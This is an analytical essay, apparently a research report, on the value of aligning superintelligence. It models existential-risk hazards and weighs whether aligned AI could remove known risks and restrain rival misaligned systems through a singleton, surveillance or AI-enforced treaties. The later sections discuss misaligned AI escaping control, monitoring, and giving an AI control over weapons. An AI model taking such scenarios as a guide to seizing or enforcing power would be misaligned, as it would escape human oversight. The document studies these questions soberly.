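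90 + p/ε.

The 90 is the expected number of years in the perils state, and everything else depends on ε. If safety research raises q by one percentage point, p rises by 0.91 of a point, because there is a 9% chance that another catastrophe comes before superintelligence does. The extra percentage point of alignment is then worth 0.0091/ε years:

- about 9 years if ε is 1 in 1,000 a year
- about 9,100 years if ε is 1 in 1 million
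- about 9 million years if ε is 1 in 1 billion.

If the transition left the hazard unchanged, at about 0.3% a year with these numbers, the same percentage point would be worth about three years. Changing the other quantities has much less effect. For example, raising α from 1% to 5% a year increases the value of the percentage point by only 8%.

These results agree with Thorstad's where the two overlap. His 160v, or 16,000 years, comes from adding 1.6 percentage points to the chance of reaching safety when the later risk is about 1 in 1 million a year. That is 10,000 years for each point, the same as the chain gives for each point added to p. The models differ in how humanity reaches safety, but after that only the later hazard matters.

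In the chain, cutting the chance of a bad transition by a tenth adds two percentage points to q if that chance is 20%, and eight if it is 80%. So someone who expects the transition to go badly has more reason to work on it, because humanity faces this danger only once. Pessimism about ε, the later hazard, would however undermine the case for this work. Someone who thinks ε is 1 in 1,000 a year should value the same work a thousand times less than someone who thinks it is 1 in 1 million, even if they agree about everything that happens before the transition.

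Lowering ε is also valuable. If the hazard in the secure state is a tenth lower, the state lasts a ninth longer on average. In the example, this is worth as much as raising q by about nine percentage points, for any constant ε above zero. An absorbing state has an ε of exactly zero, so anyone who assumes one will see no value in making it safer.

The rate of extinction from natural dangers is one reference point for how low ε could plausibly be. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts this rate for humanity below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species. If a superintelligence ended every human-made danger, created none of its own and did nothing about the natural ones, an extra percentage point of alignment would be worth at least 7,900 years. For that value to reach millions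 of years, the superintelligence would also have to protect people from natural dangers, and fail at any of its tasks less than once in hundreds of millions of years.

All of these sums assign a positive value to each year of civilisation. Sittler separates the question into the chance that civilisation reaches a given time, the number of beings alive then, and how good their lives are on average. Only the first part depends on ε. If a superintelligence kept people alive in misery, a tiny hazard would multiply the harm just as it multiplies the benefit in a good world. The chain classes such a world as "lost", with a value of zero. A negative value would be more accurate, and would make each percentage point of alignment probability worth more.

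### Growth and the end of time

The analysis so far assumes that every year has the same value. If civilisation grows, later years count for more, and the result depends even more heavily on the hazard. Thorstad works out the simple model for linear, quadratic and cubic growth, in which the tenth century is worth 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much as the first, respectively. With a constant risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v under linear growth, 4.5v under quadratic growth and 60.5v under cubic growth. With a risk of 0.02% per century, the same cut is worth 500v, 5 million v and 75 billion v.

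The same pattern holds for the secure state. Making a small ε ten times smaller makes the state ten times as valuable if value is constant, a hundred times with linear growth, a thousand times with quadratic growth and ten thousand times with cubic growth. Cubic growth represents a civilisation that expands into space in all directions at a steady speed, filling a sphere whose volume increases with the cube of time. Sittler regards this as the best anyone can hope for in the long run. Thorstad doubts that it will happen, because demographers expect the human population to shrink and because people would have to keep expanding in every direction for many centuries.

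Even without an absorbing state, the expected value of the future would be infinite if value kept growing exponentially, fast enough to offset the risk. At a risk of 20% per century, this requires growth of at least 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year. Thorstad points out that no such growth can last. If income per person kept rising by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

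An absorbing state produces infinite value in a different way. If ε is zero and each year has the same value, the secure state has infinite value because it lasts forever. Any increase in the chance of reaching it, however small, then has infinite value too. A hazard that falls fast enough for the total risk to stay finite has the same effect. Thorstad offers three replies to such arguments. Humans may be unable to produce infinite value, because they can reach only a finite region of space. Acting on tiny chances of enormous gains may be fanatical. And since nobody has settled how to make decisions about infinite values, it may be wise not to rest conclusions on any one theory.

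The usual remedy, in line with the first reply, is to assume that nothing of value can happen later than T years after the transition. The secure state is then worth about (1 − e^(−εT))/ε years. This is close to T if the hazard is too low to matter before the end, and close to 1/ε if the hazard is high enough to end civilisation well before then. The table shows what one extra percentage point of alignment is worth in each case, with constant value and the same chain as before.

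| Hazard after the transition | Future ends after 1 million years | After 1 billion years | After 1 trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 9 years | 9 years | 9 years |
| 1 in 1 million a year | 5,700 years | 9,100 years | 9,100 years |
| 1 in 1 billion a year | 9,100 years | 5.7 million years | 9.1 million years |
| Exactly zero | 9,100 years | 9.1 million years | 9.1 billion years |

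The end date makes no difference in the top row, because humanity is almost certain to be gone long before it. In the bottom row, the result is always 0.91% of whatever horizon the modeller has chosen. Setting ε to zero therefore replaces a guess about the hazard with a guess about how long the universe can support civilisation. If the future could last a trillion years, even a hazard of 1 in 1 billion would eliminate 99.9% of the value.

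Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, also assumes a final date, though some theories of the cosmos would let a civilisation continue for ever. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries, where it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Which does more good depends on the yearly chance that some later event cancels the difference the money has made, for instance by destroying the civilisation it helped to save. If humanity settles space and grows cubically, reducing existential risk does more good if this chance is below about 1.35 in 10,000. If humanity stays on Earth, the chance must be below about 1.2 in 100 million.

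The first threshold is far from an absorbing state, since the benefit would last only about 7,400 years on average. The case for reducing existential risk can therefore hold without near-perfect safety if growth makes up for the shorter future. But accepting it requires acting on very small probabilities, because Tarsney assumes that $1 million raises the chance of survival by only 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney considers this reliance on small probabilities the argument's main weakness.

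For some decisions, the choice of horizon doesn't matter. If ε is zero and the perils period contributes almost no value, the value of the future is the chance of reaching security multiplied by a very large constant. A project that adds ten percentage points to that chance is then ten times as good as one that adds one point, whatever the constant is. Sittler calls this the "trivial model" and notes that people often use it informally. It fits Bostrom's 2002 rule of thumb to maximise the chance of an "okay outcome", meaning one without existential disaster.

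Sittler criticises the trivial model for assigning no value to partial success, such as a civilisation that flourishes for a thousand centuries and then dies, and for requiring an estimate of the total risk of ever failing, which people can easily confuse with the risk in this century. In the three-state chain, the total risk is 27% when ε is zero, but 100% for any constant ε above zero, however long the secure period lasts. The trivial model therefore gives the same result for a small ε as for a large one. When the choice is between reducing existential risk and helping people alive now, the constant value the model assigns to success no longer cancels out, and the modeller has to specify it.

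### Twenty scenarios

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, is the most systematic exploration of these models. It measures time in years rather than centuries, lets risk and value follow any path over time, and lets the effect of an intervention last for any length of time. In one worked example, the risk is 0.22% a year for a century and 0.01% a year after that, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the next five years is then worth 28.6 years of the present world. Without the end date, it would be worth about 45 years. If the later risk were also lowered to 1 in 1 million a year, it would be worth about 4,500.

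The main results combine four paths of risk with five paths of value. Risk can stay constant, follow a time of perils, rise again in a second perilous period, or decay exponentially towards a floor. Value can stay constant or follow linear, quadratic, cubic or logistic growth. Logistic growth is almost exponential at first and then levels off. The table gives the value of cutting the existing risk by one ten-thousandth for five years, expressed as an equivalent length of time at the world's present value.

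| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 hours | 1 day | 9 days | 4 months | 180 years |
| Time of perils | 3 days | 11 months | 182 years | 54,600 years | 8,620 years |
| Two perilous periods | 3 days | 9 months | 147 years | 44,100 years | 6,990 years |
| Decaying | 5 hours | 1 day | 12 days | 7 months | 203 years |

The largest figure is about a hundred million times the smallest. Neither a fall in risk nor growth in value explains this range by itself. A time of perils multiplies the value of the cut by 18 if value is constant, but by about 160,000 if value grows cubically, because growth adds much more value over a long future. A falling hazard doesn't necessarily make the cut much more valuable than a constant hazard does. With the settings used here, the decaying path adds 5% if value is constant and 66% if it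 grows cubically.

All twenty values are finite. Muñoz Morán proves this by comparing each year's expected contribution with the previous year's. Under every growth path in the table, the yearly growth factor approaches 1, while the chance of surviving one more year approaches a number below 1. The contributions therefore eventually shrink at a steady rate, and their sum converges. The proof requires that the hazard never falls to zero, and Muñoz Morán says the proof fails if the risk decays exponentially to zero or if value grows exponentially without a cap.

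The absorbing state is therefore missing from all twenty scenarios. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the work, notes that because every value is finite, a scenario given minuscule credence won't overshadow the rest. This would no longer hold if one scenario had a secure state with no hazard and no end date. The summary also concludes that reducing risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which depends on many assumptions.

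One of those assumptions is the hazard after the time of perils. The table's figures for the time of perils fit the worked example's later hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year. If that hazard were 1 in 1 million a year, the three days in the table would become about eleven months, and the 54,600 years under cubic growth would become roughly 5 trillion. The table's figures will therefore seem far too low to readers who believe that aligned superintelligence would bring lasting safety, though they may still seem too high to others.

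Muñoz Morán's other main subject is persistence, or how long an intervention keeps the risk down. If risk and value are both constant, an effect that lasts 50 years is worth almost ten times as much as one that lasts five. Extending the effect from 50 years to 500 multiplies its value by about six, but extending it from 500 to 2,000 raises it by only about 50%. The returns diminish because humanity is less likely to survive to the later years of protection.

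In the time of perils scenario, the returns to a longer-lasting effect fall off sooner. Extending the effect from five years to 50 again multiplies its value by ten, but extending it from 50 to 500 little more than doubles it, because the peril lasts a century and most of the added protection comes when there is hardly any risk left to reduce. An effect that lasts 2,000 years is worth more if there is a second perilous period, since it covers that one too.

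Muñoz Morán suspects that effects on risk rarely last more than 50 years. Political and technological change tends to blunt them, and someone else might have done the same thing a few years later. Both doubts are reasonable for a treaty or a law, which reduces risk only while it is in force, but alignment work only has to affect the transition. If it makes the difference between a good transition and a bad one, it has succeeded, even if nobody uses the research again. The second doubt still applies, since other researchers might have solved the same problem in time. The first now applies to the superintelligence, which has to keep the world safe long after the alignment work has lost its influence. The yearly chance that the superintelligence fails to do so is ε.

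## First premise: aligned superintelligence can remove the known risks

The forecast that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries, which Bernard quotes, comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI. Shulman gives seven reasons for it:

- Wealth and technology will protect people from every kind of natural disaster.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation, in use everywhere, will protect them from biological threats.
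- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the nuclear winter that follows it.
- Cheap local production will shorten supply chains, so industry can regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space will survive disasters that strike only one place.
- Aligned AI will block threats from misaligned AI, and many other threats too.
- Advanced technology will make policies stable. The same AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

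Only the last two reasons involve AI. The others require wealth and good engineering, which humanity might achieve without superintelligence, though more slowly. Speed matters because the danger continues while people build the defences. If the annual risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI starts at 0.1% and halves every 50 years, the total chance of such a catastrophe is about 7%. If a superintelligence made the risk halve every five years, the total would be about 0.7%.

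Some of these measures make disasters rarer, while others make them easier to recover from, and the two effects multiply. If a disaster strikes once in 10,000 years and humanity fails to recover from one in a hundred, the existential hazard is one in a million per year. Making such disasters a hundred times rarer and failure to recover a hundred times less likely would lower the hazard by a factor of 10,000.

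### How large the known risks are

Aird (2020) collected Ord's estimates in a database with many others, including those Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong published in 2015 for the Global Challenges Foundation. The table compares Ord's estimates with Pamlin and Armstrong's for four risks. It also converts Ord's figures into yearly hazards and shows how many times smaller each would have to be to reach 1 in a billion a year. A future of a billion years would need even lower hazards.

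| Risk | Ord, per century | Pamlin and Armstrong, per century | Ord's figure as a yearly hazard | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.0001% | 1 in 2,950 | 340,000 times |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.01% | 0.00003% | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times |
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | 0.00013% | 1 in 100 million | 10 times |

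The estimates nearly agree about asteroids, which astronomers can count. They differ by a factor of about 33,000 for engineered pandemics, for which there is no record of past cases. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Pamlin and Armstrong count only extinction and collapse without recovery. But if their pandemic estimate is right, a tenfold cut in that risk would also be enough.

Ord says that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird finds this range surprisingly narrow and suspects that even years of research may leave the order of magnitude in doubt. The largest of many uncertain risk estimates is also more likely than the others to be too high.

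The best newer figures for individual risks come from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares the superforecasters' median forecasts with Ord's. They put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.01% from engineered pathogens, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.0043% from all natural disasters except disease. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, which is narrower than Ord's existential catastrophe. Even so, the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war is close to Ord's, but their figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times lower. For all causes, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

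More recent surveys ask about smaller catastrophes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked about the death of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. Some respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If so, the known risks that a superintelligence would have to remove will have changed by the time it arrives.

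### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Protecting the Earth from asteroids requires finding them early and pushing them off course. Astronomers have mapped the paths of about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord puts the chance that one of this size will hit the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Completing the survey and building spacecraft to deflect the dangerous ones would take money and time, but not superintelligence.

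The drawback, as Thorstad and Ord point out, is that a deflector can also send an asteroid towards the Earth. The natural hazard is 1 in 100 million a year, so a permanent deflection system would do more harm than good if the yearly chance of someone using it to cause a catastrophe were higher than that. A civilisation that could spot asteroids decades ahead might do better to build a deflector only when it needed one.

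Supervolcanoes are harder, because nobody knows how to stop an eruption. Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities suggests that an advanced AI might predict eruptions or reduce their effects, but may be unable to prevent them. The main threat to humanity would be several years of failed harvests from reduced sunlight. Large food stores or ways of making food without sunlight would protect against this, and again, neither obviously needs superintelligence.

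Humanity survived the eruption of Toba about 74,000 years ago, and volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could kill everyone. Estimates of how often eruptions of that size happen range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million. At the higher rate, Ord's hazard implies that about one in 17 of them would be an existential catastrophe. To lower the hazard to 1 in a billion a year, that share would have to fall to one in 17,000.

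The hard part is keeping an emergency food system working for tens of thousands of years when nobody needs it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord mentions a hypothesis that health agencies handled Covid badly because they had lost their skills over decades without a comparable crisis. A machine whose attention never lapsed would have an advantage in maintaining such a system, provided it kept its aims.

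### Engineered pandemics

By Ord's figures, the risk from engineered pandemics needs by far the largest reduction, but it also has some of the most promising defences. Ord describes two of them. One is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. Laboratories could use it on waste water or airport air to detect a new pathogen from its exponential growth, even before anyone had symptoms. The other is cleaner indoor air, using filters like those on aircraft and a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs and may do little harm to skin and eyes.

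Both work against engineered as well as natural pathogens and require little of the public, and research on them gives attackers nothing they can use. The basic technology exists, so the main obstacles are cost and political will. Ord was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States spent on biological defence even after Covid. A superintelligence could make this equipment so cheap that political will would matter less, and it could design vaccines for any pathogens that got through. Covid vaccines arrived within a year, though experts had expected them to take at least two.

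Governments and AI companies can also make attacks harder to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against misuse in the leading AI models, and a legal duty on sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. These measures would remove most of the risk added by AI, but they wouldn't reduce the total below its present level. Such epidemics are also far smaller than an existential catastrophe.

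The experts underestimated AI progress. Most expected no model to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025.

The remaining danger comes mostly from organisms that don't spread between people through indoor air. One example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Some scientists think they could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Filters might protect people inside a building, but not the crops outside, so Shulman's barriers would also have to enclose the food supply.

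### Nuclear war

Protecting humanity's future from nuclear war may not require preventing the war. Shulman claims only that neutral countries could survive a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Climate modellers disagree about how severe this would be. In one of the more pessimistic simulations, a war between the United States and Russia leads to more than 5 billion deaths, which would still leave billions of survivors. The same food supplies that would help after an eruption would help here, and building them up depends more on money than on intelligence. But in a war, unlike an eruption, an enemy can deliberately bomb the food stores.

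Ord kept his estimate low partly because there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with present arsenals to human extinction. He now thinks nuclear risk has risen, for reasons that include the invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood that arsenals will grow again after the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expires. Larger arsenals would weaken his argument for a low estimate, which is based on present arsenals.

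A superintelligence might do more by preventing war, for example by verifying treaties so well that no country could rearm in secret. The obstacle is getting countries to accept the inspections. Bernard expects great-power wars to be even harder to eliminate than natural disasters, and warns that AI could speed up arms races. Cutting the risk 10,000-fold would require, say, making wars a hundred times rarer and making humanity a hundred times less likely to die out in one. Preparation alone could improve the odds of survival, but how rare wars become depends on who has power after the transition.

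### Technology that keeps growing

Thorstad objects that technology made the world dangerous in the first place and will keep advancing. Ord supports the first claim by putting the risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century and the total risk at 1 in 6. By his estimates, human activity has made the world more than 1,600 times as dangerous as it would be from natural disasters alone. If aligned AI speeds up bioengineering, as Bernard warns it could, people may find new ways to cause harm faster than they learn to manage them.

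The usual reply is that protective technology advances too, and the outcome depends on which kind arrives first. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommends "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. A superintelligence that led the world's research would be unusually well placed to do this. For example, it could have air filters installed everywhere before it published anything that helped to design a virus. It might also recognise the worst technologies before anyone built them, as people have sometimes done. Physicists conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists who had worked towards mirror life abandoned it after recognising the danger.

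This reply works if the superintelligence, or whoever directs it, can decide the order in which discoveries become available. It doesn't help if many groups have their own superintelligences and one group wants the dangerous discovery first.

### Knowledge that anyone could use

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger is the power superintelligence gives to whoever uses it, whether or not the machine escapes control. A deep understanding of nature leads to both benefits and weapons. Quantum mechanics, for example, made much of modern medicine and materials science possible, but it also contributed to the atomic bomb.

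An aligned superintelligence would presumably refuse if a member of a doomsday cult asked it for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, but Nielsen argues that some other system would agree. He expects armed forces and open-source developers to want models without such limits, and says removing the limits is cheap. He cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars on extra training for an openly available model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen also sees a lasting asymmetry, because "understand reality" is a clear target for developers, while people will never stop arguing about what a model should refuse to do. He compares aligning a single system to making "safe matches", which would do little for fire safety unless the buildings changed too.

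Nielsen recognises one exception, in which a single organisation with an aligned superintelligence "rises to totalitarian dominance". The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued that if a singleton is coming, alignment is the right goal. Nielsen replied that AI companies will pay for alignment work anyway, so extra effort does more good elsewhere. That may be good career advice, but it doesn't show that an aligned singleton would fail to protect people. Nielsen's argument shows that the first premise is much weaker without the second, which says that the superintelligence can restrain its rivals.

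The argument draws on what Bostrom called the vulnerable world hypothesis in a 2019 paper. Under this hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at acting together. Nielsen uses a more extreme version, in which there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could end humanity and is cheap and easy to make. His candidates include engineered viruses, mirror bacteria and simple nuclear bombs. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, once mentioned a bomb-making method so simple that he preferred not to describe it. Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen thinks it likely and an acquaintance he respects thinks it extremely unlikely, but he admits that neither of them can prove it.

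A rough calculation with invented figures shows why wider access matters so much. Suppose that each year one person in 100 million would try to destroy humanity if they could. If only 10,000 people have the necessary skill, there will be one attempt every 10,000 years on average. If AI gives the skill to all 8 billion people, there will be 80 attempts a year. To keep the hazard at one in a million a year, the defences would have to stop all but one attempt in 80 million. They would need to be almost perfect, or to keep most would-be attackers from trying.

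### A defender and its price

Nielsen says the best sceptical response to his scenario is that humanity will control dangerous equipment, screen genetic sequences, and use its police and intelligence agencies, with superintelligence helping with all of it. He expects this to work for a while and then fail, because AI may advance faster than institutions can adapt. But a sufficiently capable aligned system could do the defending itself, without waiting for human institutions to adapt. For example, it could check every DNA order and every shipment of uranium.

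How intrusive this would be depends on the weapon. Nuclear bombs require scarce materials, so inspectors can concentrate on a few sites. Engineered viruses currently require synthetic DNA, and screening the companies that sell it affects few people. If someone found a recipe for ruin that needed only household chemicals, the defender would have to know what people were doing at home. Bostrom considers pervasive monitoring for this case. Bernard doubts that people would accept so much surveillance, and suggests that keeping the system aligned may also require making it less capable, which would weaken the defence.

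Defenders of the premise can answer that a superintelligence could leave existing institutions in place and intervene only to stop near-existential dangers. It could also keep its monitoring data private from all humans. This would remove some of the harm, but monitoring would still be necessary, and governments would have to let a machine overrule them on some matters. If they refused, the dangers would remain even though the system was able to remove them. The premise is that superintelligence "can" remove the known risks, but ε falls only if it actually does.

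### Testing the balance on software

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to protect against an attack with those needed to make it. Fire gives attackers a large advantage, since anyone can start one for nothing. Nielsen cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and lost another $55 billion to fires. Society copes because it is much richer than any arsonist, and a superintelligence that controlled most of the world's resources could cope with an unfavourable balance in the same way.

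Software security is the field where capable AI has so far most visibly helped both attackers and defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. By late May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and identified 23,019 possible flaws. Finding flaws proved easy, but Anthropic called the gap between finding and fixing them a major challenge.

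The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed then grew. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind these counts, adds that since September Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws and recorded only 15 more fixes.

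Part of the delay comes from people having to check the AI's reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, went through 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. The ledger also makes defenders look slower than they are, because it covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The results look much better where one organisation can find and fix flaws itself. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla patched 271 flaws that the model found in one version of its Firefox browser. Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws attackers can exploit before the software's makers have a fix.

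A long list of open flaws also doesn't mean that attackers are winning. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-aided attacks, but that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. AI has made software weaknesses easy for everyone to find, while repairs still depend on how fast human organisations work. A superintelligence that could check its own reports and write its own patches would remove much of that delay, as long as the software's owners let it install them.

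### From software to biology

Some of this also applies to biology. AI may reveal how to make a pathogen more dangerous long before hospitals and factories can respond, just as it finds software flaws before anyone repairs them. Clean air and early detection, like good security practice, work against attacks that nobody has seen before.

Biological weaknesses are harder to repair than software flaws. Once a programmer writes a patch, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and that flaw is gone. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people, some of whom will refuse it. Nobody can redesign the human body every time someone finds a weakness in it. A superintelligence might shorten the testing and automate the factories, but it would still have to move physical goods faster than the disease spread.

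Defenders also have an advantage in biology, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and time for experiments that often fail. Each of these needs gives defenders a chance to intervene, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Someone attacking software, by contrast, can try thousands of times from home. But the advantage in biology shrinks as laboratories become cheaper and more automated, which superintelligence would probably bring about.

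Cyber defence and biodefence differ most in how many failures people can survive. After most cyberattacks, people can restore the affected systems and fix the vulnerability, so stopping nearly all attacks is a good result, but it would be a poor one against pathogens capable of killing everyone. If one such attack came every ten years and the defences stopped 99.9% of them, the chance of one succeeding would be 1 in 10,000 a year, and the median time until that happened would be about 6,900 years.

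## Second premise: rival AI systems and rival powers can be held in check

An aligned superintelligence does not by itself stop anyone from building a misaligned one. If five groups develop superintelligence independently, each with the 80% chance of success used in the three-state chain, the chance that all five succeed is 33%. More groups could follow as long as people have the chips and the knowledge. If a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, somebody has to stop these later attempts or contain the results.

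One power could become strong enough to prevent any rival from arising, which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Or several powers could remain and use AI to enforce agreements among themselves.

### A singleton that prevents rivals

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes how a singleton might keep its position. It assumes only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The paper's "dominant institution" has no military or economic rival and can make as many AI systems as it needs. These systems do all the essential work, so as long as they stay loyal, nobody can weaken the institution by going on strike or refusing orders. Opponents would have to attack it, and it would have enough loyal systems to notice their preparations.

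Such an institution would deal with a later misaligned AI by finding the project early and shutting it down. It would also have to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction and from founding independent space colonies, which could grow into a threat. An aligned AI may not understand what a much more capable system is doing, so the institution might have to keep its own AI at the frontier or ban any AI more capable than its own.

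The most extreme form of monitoring would assign one AI to watch each person constantly. At 2022 prices, renting chips with about the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Watching 8 billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, almost nine times the world's output in 2017. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the cost to $7 trillion a year. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough, unless weapons that can destroy the world turn out to be easy to build.

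To get into this position, a power needs what *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. The faster the growth, the shorter the head start this takes. The paper cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy might double every year, or even every month, once machines reach human level. If leader and follower grow equally fast, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as big as the follower with yearly doublings and 64 times as big with monthly ones. The leader would also have to use its advantage before a rival's system was ready, possibly against countries with nuclear weapons.

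Bostrom and colleagues recommend a less drastic approach they call conditional stabilisation. The world would keep the option of creating a singleton or a regime of intensive surveillance, and use it only if a coordination failure would otherwise end in catastrophe. This avoids central control for as long as the world can do without it, but some actor would still need the ability to impose it.

A singleton could fail by missing a hidden project or acting too late. *AGI and Lock-in* identifies cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about such threats, since a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were centralised, but not if it were dispersed. An alien civilisation could also be stronger than the singleton, though a first encounter is probably billions of years away.

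### Why ordinary treaties are fragile

If several powers remain, they could agree not to build dangerous systems and to stop anyone else who tried, but it would be difficult to make such an agreement last. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, explains why using work by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. War harms both sides, so there is almost always a settlement that both would prefer. They may fight anyway because each hides its true strength, or because neither can trust the other to keep the settlement.

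Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever won. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from fighting and would be better off with a permanent equal split. But one country is growing, and in ten years it will have an 80% chance of winning. The declining country could then expect only 10 from a war, so the growing country could demand almost 90 without provoking one. Foreseeing this, the declining country prefers to fight now, while it can still expect 40. This is the Thucydides trap, named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

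Within a country, courts and police solve this problem by enforcing contracts. The American states created an enforcer over themselves by forming a federal government. Rival powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to do the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) proposes a treaty against superintelligence that relies on countries to punish offenders with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military operations. The treaty's success would depend on governments being willing to risk such actions decade after decade.

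Countries also have to detect violations. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah. But the two countries never agreed on a computer chip that both could trust, because each feared the other's spies would tamper with it. An article in War on the Rocks says better AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations but would also let them infer more of a country's other secrets.

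Inspections are harder to organise when a treaty has more parties. AMC Insights (2026) found that countries inspect each other directly under 95% of bilateral treaties with inspections, while 47.4% of multilateral treaties with inspections use an institution's inspectors. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and a neutral institution's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

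### Treaties that AI enforces

*Freeing Thucydides* proposes that AI could be the missing enforcer. The powers, or AI systems negotiating for them, would first agree on terms, such as a ban on certain weapons and limits on new AI. They would then train a new system together to carry out those terms. Each side could inspect the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and test copies of it. The powers would keep the weights in joint custody so that no power could change the system alone. Finally, they would give the system enough control over weapons to punish anyone who broke the agreement.

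In the example above, such a system could hold both countries to the equal split even after one had outgrown the other. It could also examine military secrets and report only whether a country was keeping its promises. Rivals whose aims seem incompatible might still agree to a lottery weighted by their strength, since both would avoid the losses of a war.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests a more modest arrangement, in which each country keeps its own AI agents but designs them to refuse any action that would breach a particular treaty. If such agents did most of a government's work, the government would find it hard to cheat, but it would still have to prove that it had no agents without this restriction. The proposal also does not cover private groups' agents, and a misaligned superintelligence might come from one of them.

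Blocking a later misaligned system therefore requires control over the means of building one. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes concentrating most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities under an international organisation. That organisation could halt a dangerous project by cutting off its access to computing power, and individual countries could also intervene. The members together need a head start over everyone outside the agreement, though none needs one over the other members. They also have to reach the agreement before any one of them becomes strong enough not to need it. If better software let people build superintelligence with fewer chips, monitoring would have to cover more and more places.

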